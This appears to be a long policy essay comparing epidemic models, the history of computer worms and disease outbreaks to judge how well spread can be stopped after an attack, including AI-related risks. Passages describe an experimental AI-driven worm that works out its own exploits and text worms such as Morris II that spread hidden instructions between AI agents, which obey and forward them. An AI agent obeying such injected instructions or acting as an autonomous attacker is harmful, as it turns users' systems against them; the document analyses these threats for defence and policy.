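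The threshold can almost disappear in some networks. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) models networks in which most computers have a few links but some, the hubs, have an enormous number. It assumes that a computer can catch the same virus again after its owner removes it. In an infinitely large network of this kind, a virus can persist however low its rate of spread. A virus that follows links at random soon reaches a hub, which passes it to a great many other computers. The average number of links is therefore a poor guide to how far the virus will spread.

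The same equations show that such a virus may infect very few computers at any one time, which falls short of the unlimited spread that advocates of denying access fear. In their model, each computer has six links on average. If an infected computer passes the virus along each link at a tenth of the rate at which owners remove it, the virus would die out in a network where every computer had exactly six links. With hubs it survives, but on only about 7% of computers. If the rate of spread is halved, it survives on about a quarter of 1%. So mitigation can still prevent most of the harm, even though it can't eliminate the virus.

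Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this explained a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared within two months, but the rest lasted 6 to 14 months on average, depending on the type, while infecting only a tiny share of computers. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report, so the viruses' persistence seems to have depended more on whether people used the software than on whether it existed.

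According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the result doesn't apply when very large hubs are rare enough, and the usual threshold then returns in full. Every real network also has a largest hub, so it has some threshold, though this may be too low to matter. Hubs also give defenders an obvious place to start, since protecting a few can block more transmission than protecting thousands of ordinary machines.

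### Locks, sprinklers and sea walls

Economists make a similar distinction. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) calls anything that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and anything that makes it smaller "self-insurance". A lock on the door is self-protection against burglary, and a sprinkler is self-insurance against fire. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extended these ideas to national security. Denying attackers access to an AI model would be self-protection, and treating the people they make ill would be self-insurance.

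Measures against spread can be self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, or self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. Masks are self-insurance for a government whose country is already under attack, and self-protection for a healthy person on a bus. That person's mask also protects the other passengers, who don't pay for it. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that people who can contaminate one another and can't coordinate spend too little on protecting themselves. This is one reason why a government may have to pay for cleaner air in private buildings.

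Economic models usually assume that the first dollar spent on a measure does the most good. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, assume this of both self-protection and self-insurance, which implies that people should always spend at least a little on each. Stopping spread can be an exception, because near the threshold the last small reduction in R does far more good than the first. A government that can afford to lower R only from 3 to 2.9 might do better to spend the money on treatment. With a larger budget, it might do best to spend nearly all of it on bringing R below 1.

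In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer drew another distinction, based on how individual efforts combine to produce a public good. He imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on whoever has built the least. He called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the greatest effort counts, and with an ordinary public good, everyone's efforts add up.

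Keeping a dangerous AI model from attackers is mostly a weakest-link good. If five companies have equally capable models and one leaks its parameters, the other four's security no longer keeps the capability from attackers. Detecting a new disease is closer to a best-shot good, since one laboratory that identifies it can warn the whole world.

Within a city, stopping the spread is closer to an ordinary public good. R is an average, so a person who refuses to wear a mask raises it slightly but doesn't undo what everyone else has done. If defenders need to block 67% of transmission and can block 80%, they can fail many times and still stop the outbreak. The slogan that defenders must win every time therefore describes guarding a model better than it describes controlling an outbreak.

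Hirshleifer found that people are less inclined to leave the work to others when a shared good depends on its weakest link, because anyone who does too little lowers everyone's safety, including their own. That gives AI companies some reason to protect their models well, but this incentive works less well if one company thinks the danger is imaginary.

Eliminating a disease worldwide is also a weakest-link good, because the disease can return from any country where it is still spreading. Thompson and colleagues point out that an outbreak may be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one that lacks tests and vaccines. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones pay for tests and vaccines.

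## What computer worms show about stopping spread after release

In the standard models, defenders can contain a spreading attack if they notice it early and quickly bring R below 1. Computer worms show how often they manage this in practice. People have released many since 1988, and researchers have measured the spread of some almost minute by minute.

### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm now named after him. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) describes it as the first well-known program to spread itself across a network through security flaws. It infected several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install another anyway one time in seven, in case the answer was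 faked. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The slowdown alerted their owners, and programmers at several universities worked out repairs within a day or so. People were able to stop this worm after its release, but Morris's mistake had made it very easy to notice.

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software on July 19, 2001, and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that it and its later versions cost more than $2.6 billion to clean up. Administrators protected parts of the internet by blocking the worm from individual networks, but this didn't halt it. It stopped because its author had programmed it to spread only until the 20th of the month and then attack the White House website. It started spreading again on August 1. Most owners took 16 days to repair the flaw it exploited,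 and thousands still hadn't after six weeks.

Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was much faster. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had fixed about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. A fuller study by the same researchers, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

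Within an hour, many networks were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and block without disturbing anything else. But by then nearly every vulnerable machine had the worm, so the blocking freed up the networks but did nothing to limit the spread. The worm's growth had slowed after about three minutes only because its copies were competing for the same internet connections.

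Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Washington state. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives. The worm was also easy to remove. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said owners only had to restart the database software, install the patch or close the entry point. The harm was modest because the worm's author did not make it destructive or hard to remove, and the speed of the response had little to do with it.

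### How fast containment has to act

Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red to find how quickly an automatic defence would have to act. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and counted a defence as fully effective if, in at least 95 out of 100 runs, no more than 1% of those machines were infected after 24 hours.

"Internet Quarantine" compared two methods of containing a worm. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so it needs an update for every new victim. A content filter recognises the worm itself, so one update blocks every copy. Against a worm as fast as Code Red, the blacklist had to react to each infection within 20 minutes, while the filter could start as late as two hours after the first one. Against a worm ten times as fast, the limits were 3 minutes for the blacklist and 18 minutes for the filter, just to keep infections to 10%. Slammer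 would have left even less time, because its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Starting from a single machine, it would have infected 1% of its 75,000 victims in about 80 seconds.

These figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also tried having only the 100 largest networks filter traffic. A worm that made 100 attempts a second still infected 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, even when the filters reacted in under a second.

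At 100 attempts a second, an infected machine makes 8.6 million attempts in a day. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so by a rough calculation each early victim would infect about 700 others that day, an R of about 700. Blocking the worm on the 100 largest networks, which cover 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable machines, would still leave an R of seven or eight. To get R below 1, defenders would have to block almost 99.9% of attempts, compared with two-thirds of transmissions for a disease with an R of 3. Alternatively, they could disconnect every infected machine within about two minutes.

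Moore and colleagues concluded that a system that could do this would be very hard to build. They didn't expect repairs to help during an outbreak, because people need days to write and test one. Conditions have improved since 2003, because most home and office computers now sit behind equipment that ignores unexpected connections, and Windows installs most repairs automatically. But millions of machines still lacked the latest repairs when later worms spread.

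### Repairs that people hadn't installed

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw it used, and infected several million machines. Security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to cut the worm off from its creators, mainly by taking control of the addresses it would contact for instructions. This mostly worked, and the creators never used the worm on the scale people had feared. But the group couldn't clean other people's computers, and hundreds of thousands were still infected years later.

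In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked the files on hundreds of thousands of machines within days and demanded money to unlock them. Hospitals in the UK's National Health Service cancelled appointments and turned ambulances away, and the government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm was trying to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it to track the infections. The worm stopped whenever that address responded, so Hutchins had halted it by accident.

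NotPetya followed in June. *Bending the Curve* (2026) contrasts WannaCry, which spread by itself from the start, with NotPetya, which arrived in an infected update to a legitimate program and then spread inside each organisation. The program was accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used, and the worm reached several multinational companies through their offices there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the computer holding it offline before the worm could reach it.

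Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw in March, two months before WannaCry and three months before NotPetya. Microsoft's president said the attack method came from the US National Security Agency. The agency had tried to keep the method to itself, but a single leak gave it to the makers of both worms. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to get into patched computers, so a company that had patched most of its computers could still lose nearly all of them.

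| Worm | Machines infected | Repair available beforehand | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Several thousand | No | Repairs written during the outbreak |
| Code Red, 2001 | About 360,000 | Yes, for a month | A date in the worm's own code |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Yes, for six months | Few vulnerable machines left |
| Conficker, 2008 | Several million | Yes, for a month | Gradual patching and cleaning |
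| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands | Yes, for two months | A switch in its code, triggered by accident |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tens of thousands at least | Yes, for three months | Few machines left within reach |

Only the Morris worm ended mainly because people responded quickly. In the other five cases, the best defence already existed when the worm appeared, and too few people had installed it.

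### Worms in shared software

The worms of 2025 and 2026 spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made code, called packages. Packages often rely on other packages, so programmers may install one they have never heard of. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches their computer for passwords and keys. If it finds one that lets it publish on npm, it adds itself to the packages that person publishes, exposing everyone who installs them.

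The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, infected over 180 packages in September 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Trust Wallet links $8.5M browser extension hack to industry-wide Sha1-Hulud attack*. Pandya, van der Zee and Brown (2025), of the security firm Socket, reported that some of these packages belonged to the security company CrowdStrike and that npm quickly removed them.

A second version in November infected 796 packages, which together were downloaded more than 20 million times a week. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this version was designed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, though it may have done so on few machines. The harm continued after the spread stopped. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, said in a post-mortem quoted by The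 Hacker News (2025) that the worm had probably exposed the keys that a thief later used to publish a fake version of its browser extension. The thief stole about $8.5 million.

In May 2026, attackers published 84 worm-infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites (Infosecurity Magazine, *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, 2026). Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, but TanStack thought detection could have taken far longer if the worm hadn't accidentally broken some automatic tests (InfoQ, 2026). Removing the infected versions was slower because npm, the registry that hosted them, doesn't let programmers delete a version that other packages rely on (devtake). npm's staff took down the last of them about four and a half hours after the first appeared. By the next day the worm seemed to be slowing, according to Semgrep's *Children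 of Shai-Hulud* (2026), but it had already got into two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed passwords or keys stored with the company's code (Paganini, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, 2026).

On May 12, the day after the TanStack attack, someone published the worm's complete source code. Antipov (2026), in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код*, writes that researchers warned almost at once that other attackers would adapt it. The attackers behind the next big worm, ChainDrop, registered their first web addresses ten days later, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and struck on August 4. Defenders had 12 weeks of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, but npm was still open to the same kind of attack at the end of it.

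Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that at 09:08 UTC, a comment from the hijacked account warned people not to publish anything until someone had investigated. The first infected package, a storage tool called keyv, still appeared at 09:35, and nine more followed between 10:09 and 10:15. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages in under four hours. The total was still rising at 18:10, more than eight hours after the first release. The warning came early enough to have prevented most of the spread, but nobody blocked the worm in time.

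Estimates of ChainDrop's reach vary widely. On August 5, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 430 infected packages. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) cites the security firm Aikido's count of at least 868 packages and more than 1,380 infected versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also reports more than 1,300 versions. TechRadar seems to have mistaken this figure for the number of packages in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

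The figure of two billion monthly installs describes the packages' normal traffic, not the number of infected computers, and Antipov points out that one project may download several of the packages. Unit 42 detected the worm running in only 10 separate environments, though it also found 453 public collections of files that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data. The worm probably infected far more than 10 computers, but nobody has shown that the number was close to the number of downloads.

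Attackers can also try to make the response dangerous. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned that ChainDrop contained a trap that would run the attackers' commands when a victim cancelled a stolen key, and advised people to disconnect the machine before cancelling the key. Unit 42 found that the code that would have set the trap never ran in the copy it examined.

Unlike Slammer, these worms depend on a single registry, which can remove an infected version for everyone at once. The security company Elastic advises programmers not to install new versions immediately, according to Antipov. If most of them waited a day, and npm removed infected versions within hours, the worm would reach few new machines and R could fall below 1. But people would also wait a day for urgent repairs. The change still seems worth making because the attacks have continued. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain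 Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists another case from after ChainDrop, and Unit 42 describes further attacks in April and June.

### PHP2Shell

Defenders did better in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Although PHP2Shell was not a worm, a worm like Code Red needs serious flaws like these in many machines open to the internet. PHP's developers released emergency fixes, and some websites restricted access, before anyone had reported mass exploitation.

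This suggests that defenders can sometimes act before an outbreak. It isn't proof, since there may have been no outbreak because nobody finished a worm in time or wanted to release one. But website owners, unlike Code Red's victims, did accept some disruption before they had seen a large attack.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

The older worms came with a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they used was enough to stop them. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether an AI model could remove that limit. Their experimental worm examines each machine it finds, works out how to get in, and tries another approach if one fails. The researchers ran it only on an isolated network and left important details out of the paper.

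The worm had a week to spread without human help through a network of 33 virtual machines. Over 15 runs, it took full control of 23.1 machines on average and placed working copies of itself on 20.4. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

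The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none of the machines had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone watching for attacks. The results show that the worm can spread among undefended machines, but they can't be used to estimate its R in a real company. Any outbreak that starts with one machine and reaches 20.4 more averages about 0.95 new infections per infected machine, because each machine except the first is infected by exactly one other. To estimate R, researchers would have to watch the early spread through a network where most machines were well protected.

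The worm also spread slowly. It made about one new copy every eight hours, and the number of copies grew roughly linearly before levelling off, whereas Slammer's doubled every few seconds. A real attacker's worm might have spread even more slowly at first, because Guan and colleagues gave theirs a shared pool of computing power. A security team with a day to respond would have a much better chance against this worm than against Slammer.

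More worryingly, the worm could also exploit new flaws. In separate tests, it used public notices to attack three machines with flaws that had become known only in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The victims of WannaCry had two months to install the patch, and many didn't. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would leave owners much less time.

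No AI company could have stopped the worm by refusing its requests or closing its account. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single high-end graphics chip, so it could run copies of the model on suitable machines it took over. Governments can't recall that model, but keeping better ones away from attackers for a while could still help. Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from faulty code, which a more capable model would write less often.

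### Text that spreads between AI agents

Some experimental worms consist only of text. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for someone, reads a message with hidden instructions, follows them and passes the message on to other agents. Morris II, built by Stav Cohen and colleagues, spread this way between AI email assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports isolated tests on three agent systems in which similar messages passed through chains of three agents without human action after the first message was sent.

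*AgentWorm* (2026), originally called ClawWorm, estimates R at 4.2 for agents that use one particularly obedient model. It multiplies a measured success rate of 84% by an assumed five contacts per agent. If each agent contacted only one other, R would be 0.84 and the worm would die out. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how people connect their agents, and limiting how many others each agent can contact might do as much good as making the models less obedient.

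### What Kurzweil and Joy got right

Kurzweil's "immune system" for computers has been much better at recovery than at stopping a fast outbreak. The internet survived all of these worms, and most victims got their machines working again. But Slammer had run out of new machines to infect by the time people were blocking it. Luck also played a large part in halting WannaCry.

It is harder to check his estimate that the damage from self-copying software is much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers. NotPetya, the costliest of these worms, by itself did more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. For the estimate to hold that year, the benefit from computers and networks had to be well over $10 trillion, a sum equal to about an eighth of the world's economic output. The benefit may have been that large, so NotPetya doesn't clearly refute the estimate.

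A self-copying program can disrupt whatever people use a network for. Joy therefore underestimated the harm when he thought that the worst such a program could do was disable a machine or take down a network. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, and NotPetya left Maersk unable to run many of its ports. But Joy's claim that defences come too late describes Slammer well. He was more afraid of harm that nobody could undo. Worms have caused little of that so far, because the owner of an infected computer can usually wipe it and restore the files from a backup.

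Luck partly limited the damage from past worms. Slammer's author could have made it erase the 75,000 machines it infected, most of them within ten minutes. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya using a domain controller in Ghana that survived because a power cut had taken it offline. As with other fat-tailed losses, the absence of a worse outbreak so far is weak evidence that defences would cope with one.

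Worms therefore only partly support the premise that nobody can limit the loss after one attack succeeds. Nobody could limit the number of infections from the fastest worms, but organisations that already had backups and divided networks could limit the damage from each infection. *Bending the Curve* compares well-divided, quickly patched networks to partly vaccinated populations. This supports hardening more than relying on response, and hardening also helps when a capability leaks, as the National Security Agency's did. Worms like the one in Toronto could make patching less effective, because they can use published patches to find weaknesses to attack, but offline backups would work just as well against them.

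## What disease outbreaks show about stopping spread after release

Stopping the spread matters more for diseases than for computer worms, because death is irreversible, while owners can often restore an infected computer from a backup. Health services have sometimes stopped a disease from spreading and sometimes failed badly. The table compares the 2001 anthrax attack, which used a germ that doesn't pass between people, with natural outbreaks of two diseases that do, SARS and COVID-19. The anthrax figures come from Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, the SARS figures from WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), and the COVID-19 deaths from WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026).

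| | Anthrax letters, 2001 | SARS, 2002–2003 | COVID-19, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes between people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cases | 22 | 8,096 | More than 770 million reported |
| Deaths | 5 | 774 | 22.1 million in 2020–2023 |
| Duration | About eight weeks | Under eight months | Still circulating after seven years |

The COVID-19 figure is the number of deaths above what was expected without the pandemic, so it includes people who died because hospitals were full. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease itself.

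### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores in or near Trenton, New Jersey. Investigators recovered two postmarked September 18 and addressed to news organisations, and two postmarked October 9 and addressed to US senators. The illnesses came in two clusters, separated by 13 days in which nobody fell ill. As expected of a bounded harm, the second cluster began only after the attacker had posted more letters.

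The letters still infected people the attacker hadn't addressed them to. High-speed sorting machines may have blown spores into the air, and 12 of the 22 patients handled mail for a living. The last to fall ill was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. But no patient gave the disease to anyone else.

Quick treatment helped where people knew they had been exposed. Staff in Senator Tom Daschle's office opened a letter on October 15, recognised the danger and soon began taking antibiotics. Of 625 people tested after possible exposure in the building, 28 had spores in their noses, yet none of the 22 patients worked in that office. The same letter had already passed through the Brentwood postal centre in Washington. Workers there started antibiotics only after colleagues had fallen ill, and two Brentwood workers died.

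The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could be tried. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, keeping outsiders away from anthrax would not have prevented the attack, because Ivins needed access to anthrax for his job.

### Why SARS stopped and COVID-19 didn't

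Closely related viruses cause SARS and COVID-19, and early estimates of their R overlapped, yet COVID-19 has killed more than 28,000 times as many people. The main reason is that more COVID-19 transmission happens before people have symptoms, a factor Fraser and colleagues had identified in 2004.

In SARS patients, the amount of virus peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, so health services had several days to isolate each patient before the most infectious period. The late peak also meant that much of the danger was in hospitals, so governments knew which buildings to protect first. WHO counted 1,706 health workers among the patients, about a fifth of the total. In Viet Nam, health workers made up more than half.

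Taiwan found only 23 probable SARS cases in the first month of its outbreak. Then, in mid-April 2003, a lapse in infection control at one hospital let the disease spread through its wards and into the community. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) describes how the authorities tightened hospital procedures and persuaded people to check themselves for fever and report quickly to special clinics. Patients then had less time to infect others before they were isolated. Taiwan isolated its last patient on June 15, and on July 5 WHO announced that Taiwan had broken every known chain of transmission.

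SARS was only narrowly contained. WHO said the effort had taken "extraordinary measures that are difficult to sustain over time", and that health systems at every major outbreak site were at the limit of their capacity. Yet SARS was about as favourable a case as defenders could hope for, because people rarely, if ever, passed it on before they felt ill.

Isolating people sick with COVID-19 came too late to prevent much of the spread. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that patients reached hospital or isolation faster over the first weeks. That probably lowered R, but it also left people with few symptoms causing a growing share of the remaining infections, which isolating patients even faster would not prevent. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews a model in which tracing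 contacts and isolating cases could stop an outbreak with an R above 2.5 if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. For COVID-19, probably more than half of transmission came before symptoms.

Some governments did stop COVID-19 for a while. Thompson and colleagues list Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China among the countries that tried to eliminate the virus. New Zealand, which had the advantage of being a remote group of islands, closed its border and locked down early. It had recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths among five million people by the end of 2021, by which time most adults had been vaccinated. So COVID-19 could be controlled by measures that most governments were unwilling or unable to keep up.

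Fraser and colleagues calculated that isolating 90% of smallpox patients might not be enough to control an outbreak, but that tracing and quarantining their contacts as well would readily control it. Pandemic influenza would be very hard to control even if both measures were 90% effective, because so much of its spread happens before people have symptoms. HIV has killed more than 40 million people. It spreads far more slowly than influenza, but Fraser and colleagues thought the same measures would have done little in its early years, because people pass it on long before they develop AIDS.

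Whether a harm can spread is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will kill. SARS spread to 29 countries and territories but killed fewer people than the 1984 chemical leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands in one city. Advocates of denying access might reply that nobody knows in advance whether the next outbreak will resemble SARS or COVID-19.

### How bad the worst outbreaks are

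The size of that gamble depends on how often outbreaks become enormous. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They found that the death tolls were extremely fat-tailed. When they fitted a standard curve to the largest events, the expected death toll was infinite. Under such a curve, the average death toll of past epidemics never stabilizes, because an epidemic far deadlier than any before it eventually raises the average again.

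An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the curve to stop at the world's population, which made the average finite. They advised governments to act early, before knowing how bad a new outbreak is, which is much the same advice as in Taleb's paper on ruin.

The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data in 2021 and found the result inconclusive. A lognormal curve, which also allows huge events but has a finite average without any adjustment, fitted the death tolls equally well. When he generated artificial epidemics from such a curve, he couldn't distinguish them statistically from the real ones. The data cover only 72 events, few of them very large, which is not enough to tell the two curves apart. Many of the older death tolls are little more than guesses, though Cirillo and Taleb found that varying them didn't change their conclusion.

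Corral's criticism seems right, and it weakens any argument that relies on infinite expected harm. It weakens the case for preparing much less, because on either curve a few giant epidemics cause most of the deaths. A bigger problem here is that the list starts at 1,000 deaths, so it can't show how many outbreaks end before that. A history of natural epidemics also can't show how likely a deliberate attack is to start an epidemic.

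### How quickly vaccines arrive

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, several years faster than any previous vaccine had been developed. In a trial of about 43,000 people, the vaccine cut symptomatic infections by 95%. Modellers at Imperial College London later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use.

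Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce vaccines quickly, cost $18 billion, according to Nabi (2026) in *Biodefense Blind Spot*. The pandemic cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate cited in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. The programme cost about 0.1% of that.

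In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and the US adopted it in its 2022 biodefence strategy. Imperial College researchers used another model to estimate that meeting the goal for COVID-19 would have saved 8.3 million more lives. Nobody has yet met it for a germ that was new to science. The most encouraging case is Uganda, where doctors began a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after the government declared an outbreak in January 2025. They could start quickly because researchers had already developed the vaccine and had doses ready.

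Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to do the same for whole families of viruses, by paying for prototype vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new member. They also want hospitals to keep clinical trials ready to start. The government has moved in the other direction on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived first in 2020. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

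Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes a Munich Security Conference exercise about a fictional pandemic in which cases grew from about 55,000 to 363,000 in four weeks, doubling about every ten days. At that rate, cases would grow about 1,000-fold in 100 days. If they doubled every three days, as COVID-19 cases did in Europe, most of the population could catch the disease before the first vaccine was ready. Vaccines can end a pandemic, but other measures have to slow the spread until they are available.

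### Masks, clean air and germicidal light

Physical defences could do that because people can use them from the first day, whatever the germ is. They work very well in laboratory tests. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, must filter out at least 95% of very small test particles to be certified. Far-UVC lamps give out a type of ultraviolet light that seems to be much safer for skin and eyes than older types. Researchers reported in 2022 that five of these lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98% in a room-sized test chamber in Scotland.

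The effects in daily life have been much smaller or uncertain. The largest mask trial covered about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Handing out masks and encouraging people to wear them raised proper mask wearing from 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic COVID-19 infections by about 9%. If transmission fell by the same amount, this would have stopped an epidemic only if R was already below 1.1. But most people in those villages still weren't wearing a mask, and the masks were cloth or surgical ones, which filter less well than respirators.

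A trial among 1,009 health workers in four countries was inconclusive about whether N95 respirators protect better than surgical masks. About 9.3% of those with respirators caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% of those with surgical masks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Health workers can also catch the virus at home or in the canteen, where neither group wore a mask.

Ultraviolet light has a similar record. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and 35% of the animals caught the disease. With ultraviolet lamps on in the ward, 9.5% of a second group did. But in a trial at four Australian care homes, published in 2025, residents had only about 9% fewer respiratory infections with germicidal lamps in use, and this difference too could have been due to chance.

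These measures work less well in daily life than in the laboratory because a lamp protects people only while they are in the room, and a mask only while they wear it. If an outbreak were killing one in ten of the people it infected, many more people would probably keep their masks on than did in the Bangladeshi villages, but that is a guess. It is also a guess that these measures together would bring R below 1 for a disease like COVID-19. Researchers can multiply the measures' effects in a model, but nobody has tested the whole combination in a city.

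These measures are also far from ready. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but it is voluntary unless a local building code adopts it. In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still asking the government to fund the capacity to supply protective equipment quickly. Stockpiling respirators is probably the easiest measure, because it requires no building work and respirators can last for years in a warehouse.

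### Finding an outbreak sooner

Infected people shed many kinds of virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. In New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020, the amount of COVID-19 virus in sewage rose and fell six to eight days ahead of reported test results and one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. If cases double every three days, acting six days sooner means facing a quarter as many infections.

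Sewage monitoring has already prompted action. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage when no patient in the city was known to have polio, and offered an extra dose of vaccine to children aged one to nine. But the laboratories in London and New Haven knew which virus to look for. Laboratories might not think to test for an engineered germ.

Nabi thinks the American government's disease surveillance would miss a synthetic germ with an unfamiliar genome, because it looks in patients' samples for variants of known germs. He would instead monitor orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, which might catch an attacker before a release but would be useless afterwards. Esvelt's plan for routine genetic sequencing is a better answer, because it doesn't require a match with a known germ. Small programmes already sequence sewage in this way. The United States is far from having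 a nationwide system, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to set requirements for one and create a trust fund to pay for it.

Nabi's stronger point is that an attacker might alter a germ so that existing vaccines or drugs no longer work against it. Experience with natural outbreaks wouldn't show how well governments can cope with that. Respirators and ultraviolet lamps are less vulnerable to this problem. So it would be a mistake to spend all the money on vaccines, even though they did much better in trials than masks and lamps.

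### Whether AI makes an attack more likely

This matters for AI policy only if AI models help people do the laboratory work. By early 2025 the models were very good at answering questions about that work. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices could use such models to answer hard biology questions on a computer. They got about 5% right with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI as well.

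Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on work of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on standard virus research. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models, with some safety filters switched off, in addition to the internet. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

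AI may still have helped, since the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

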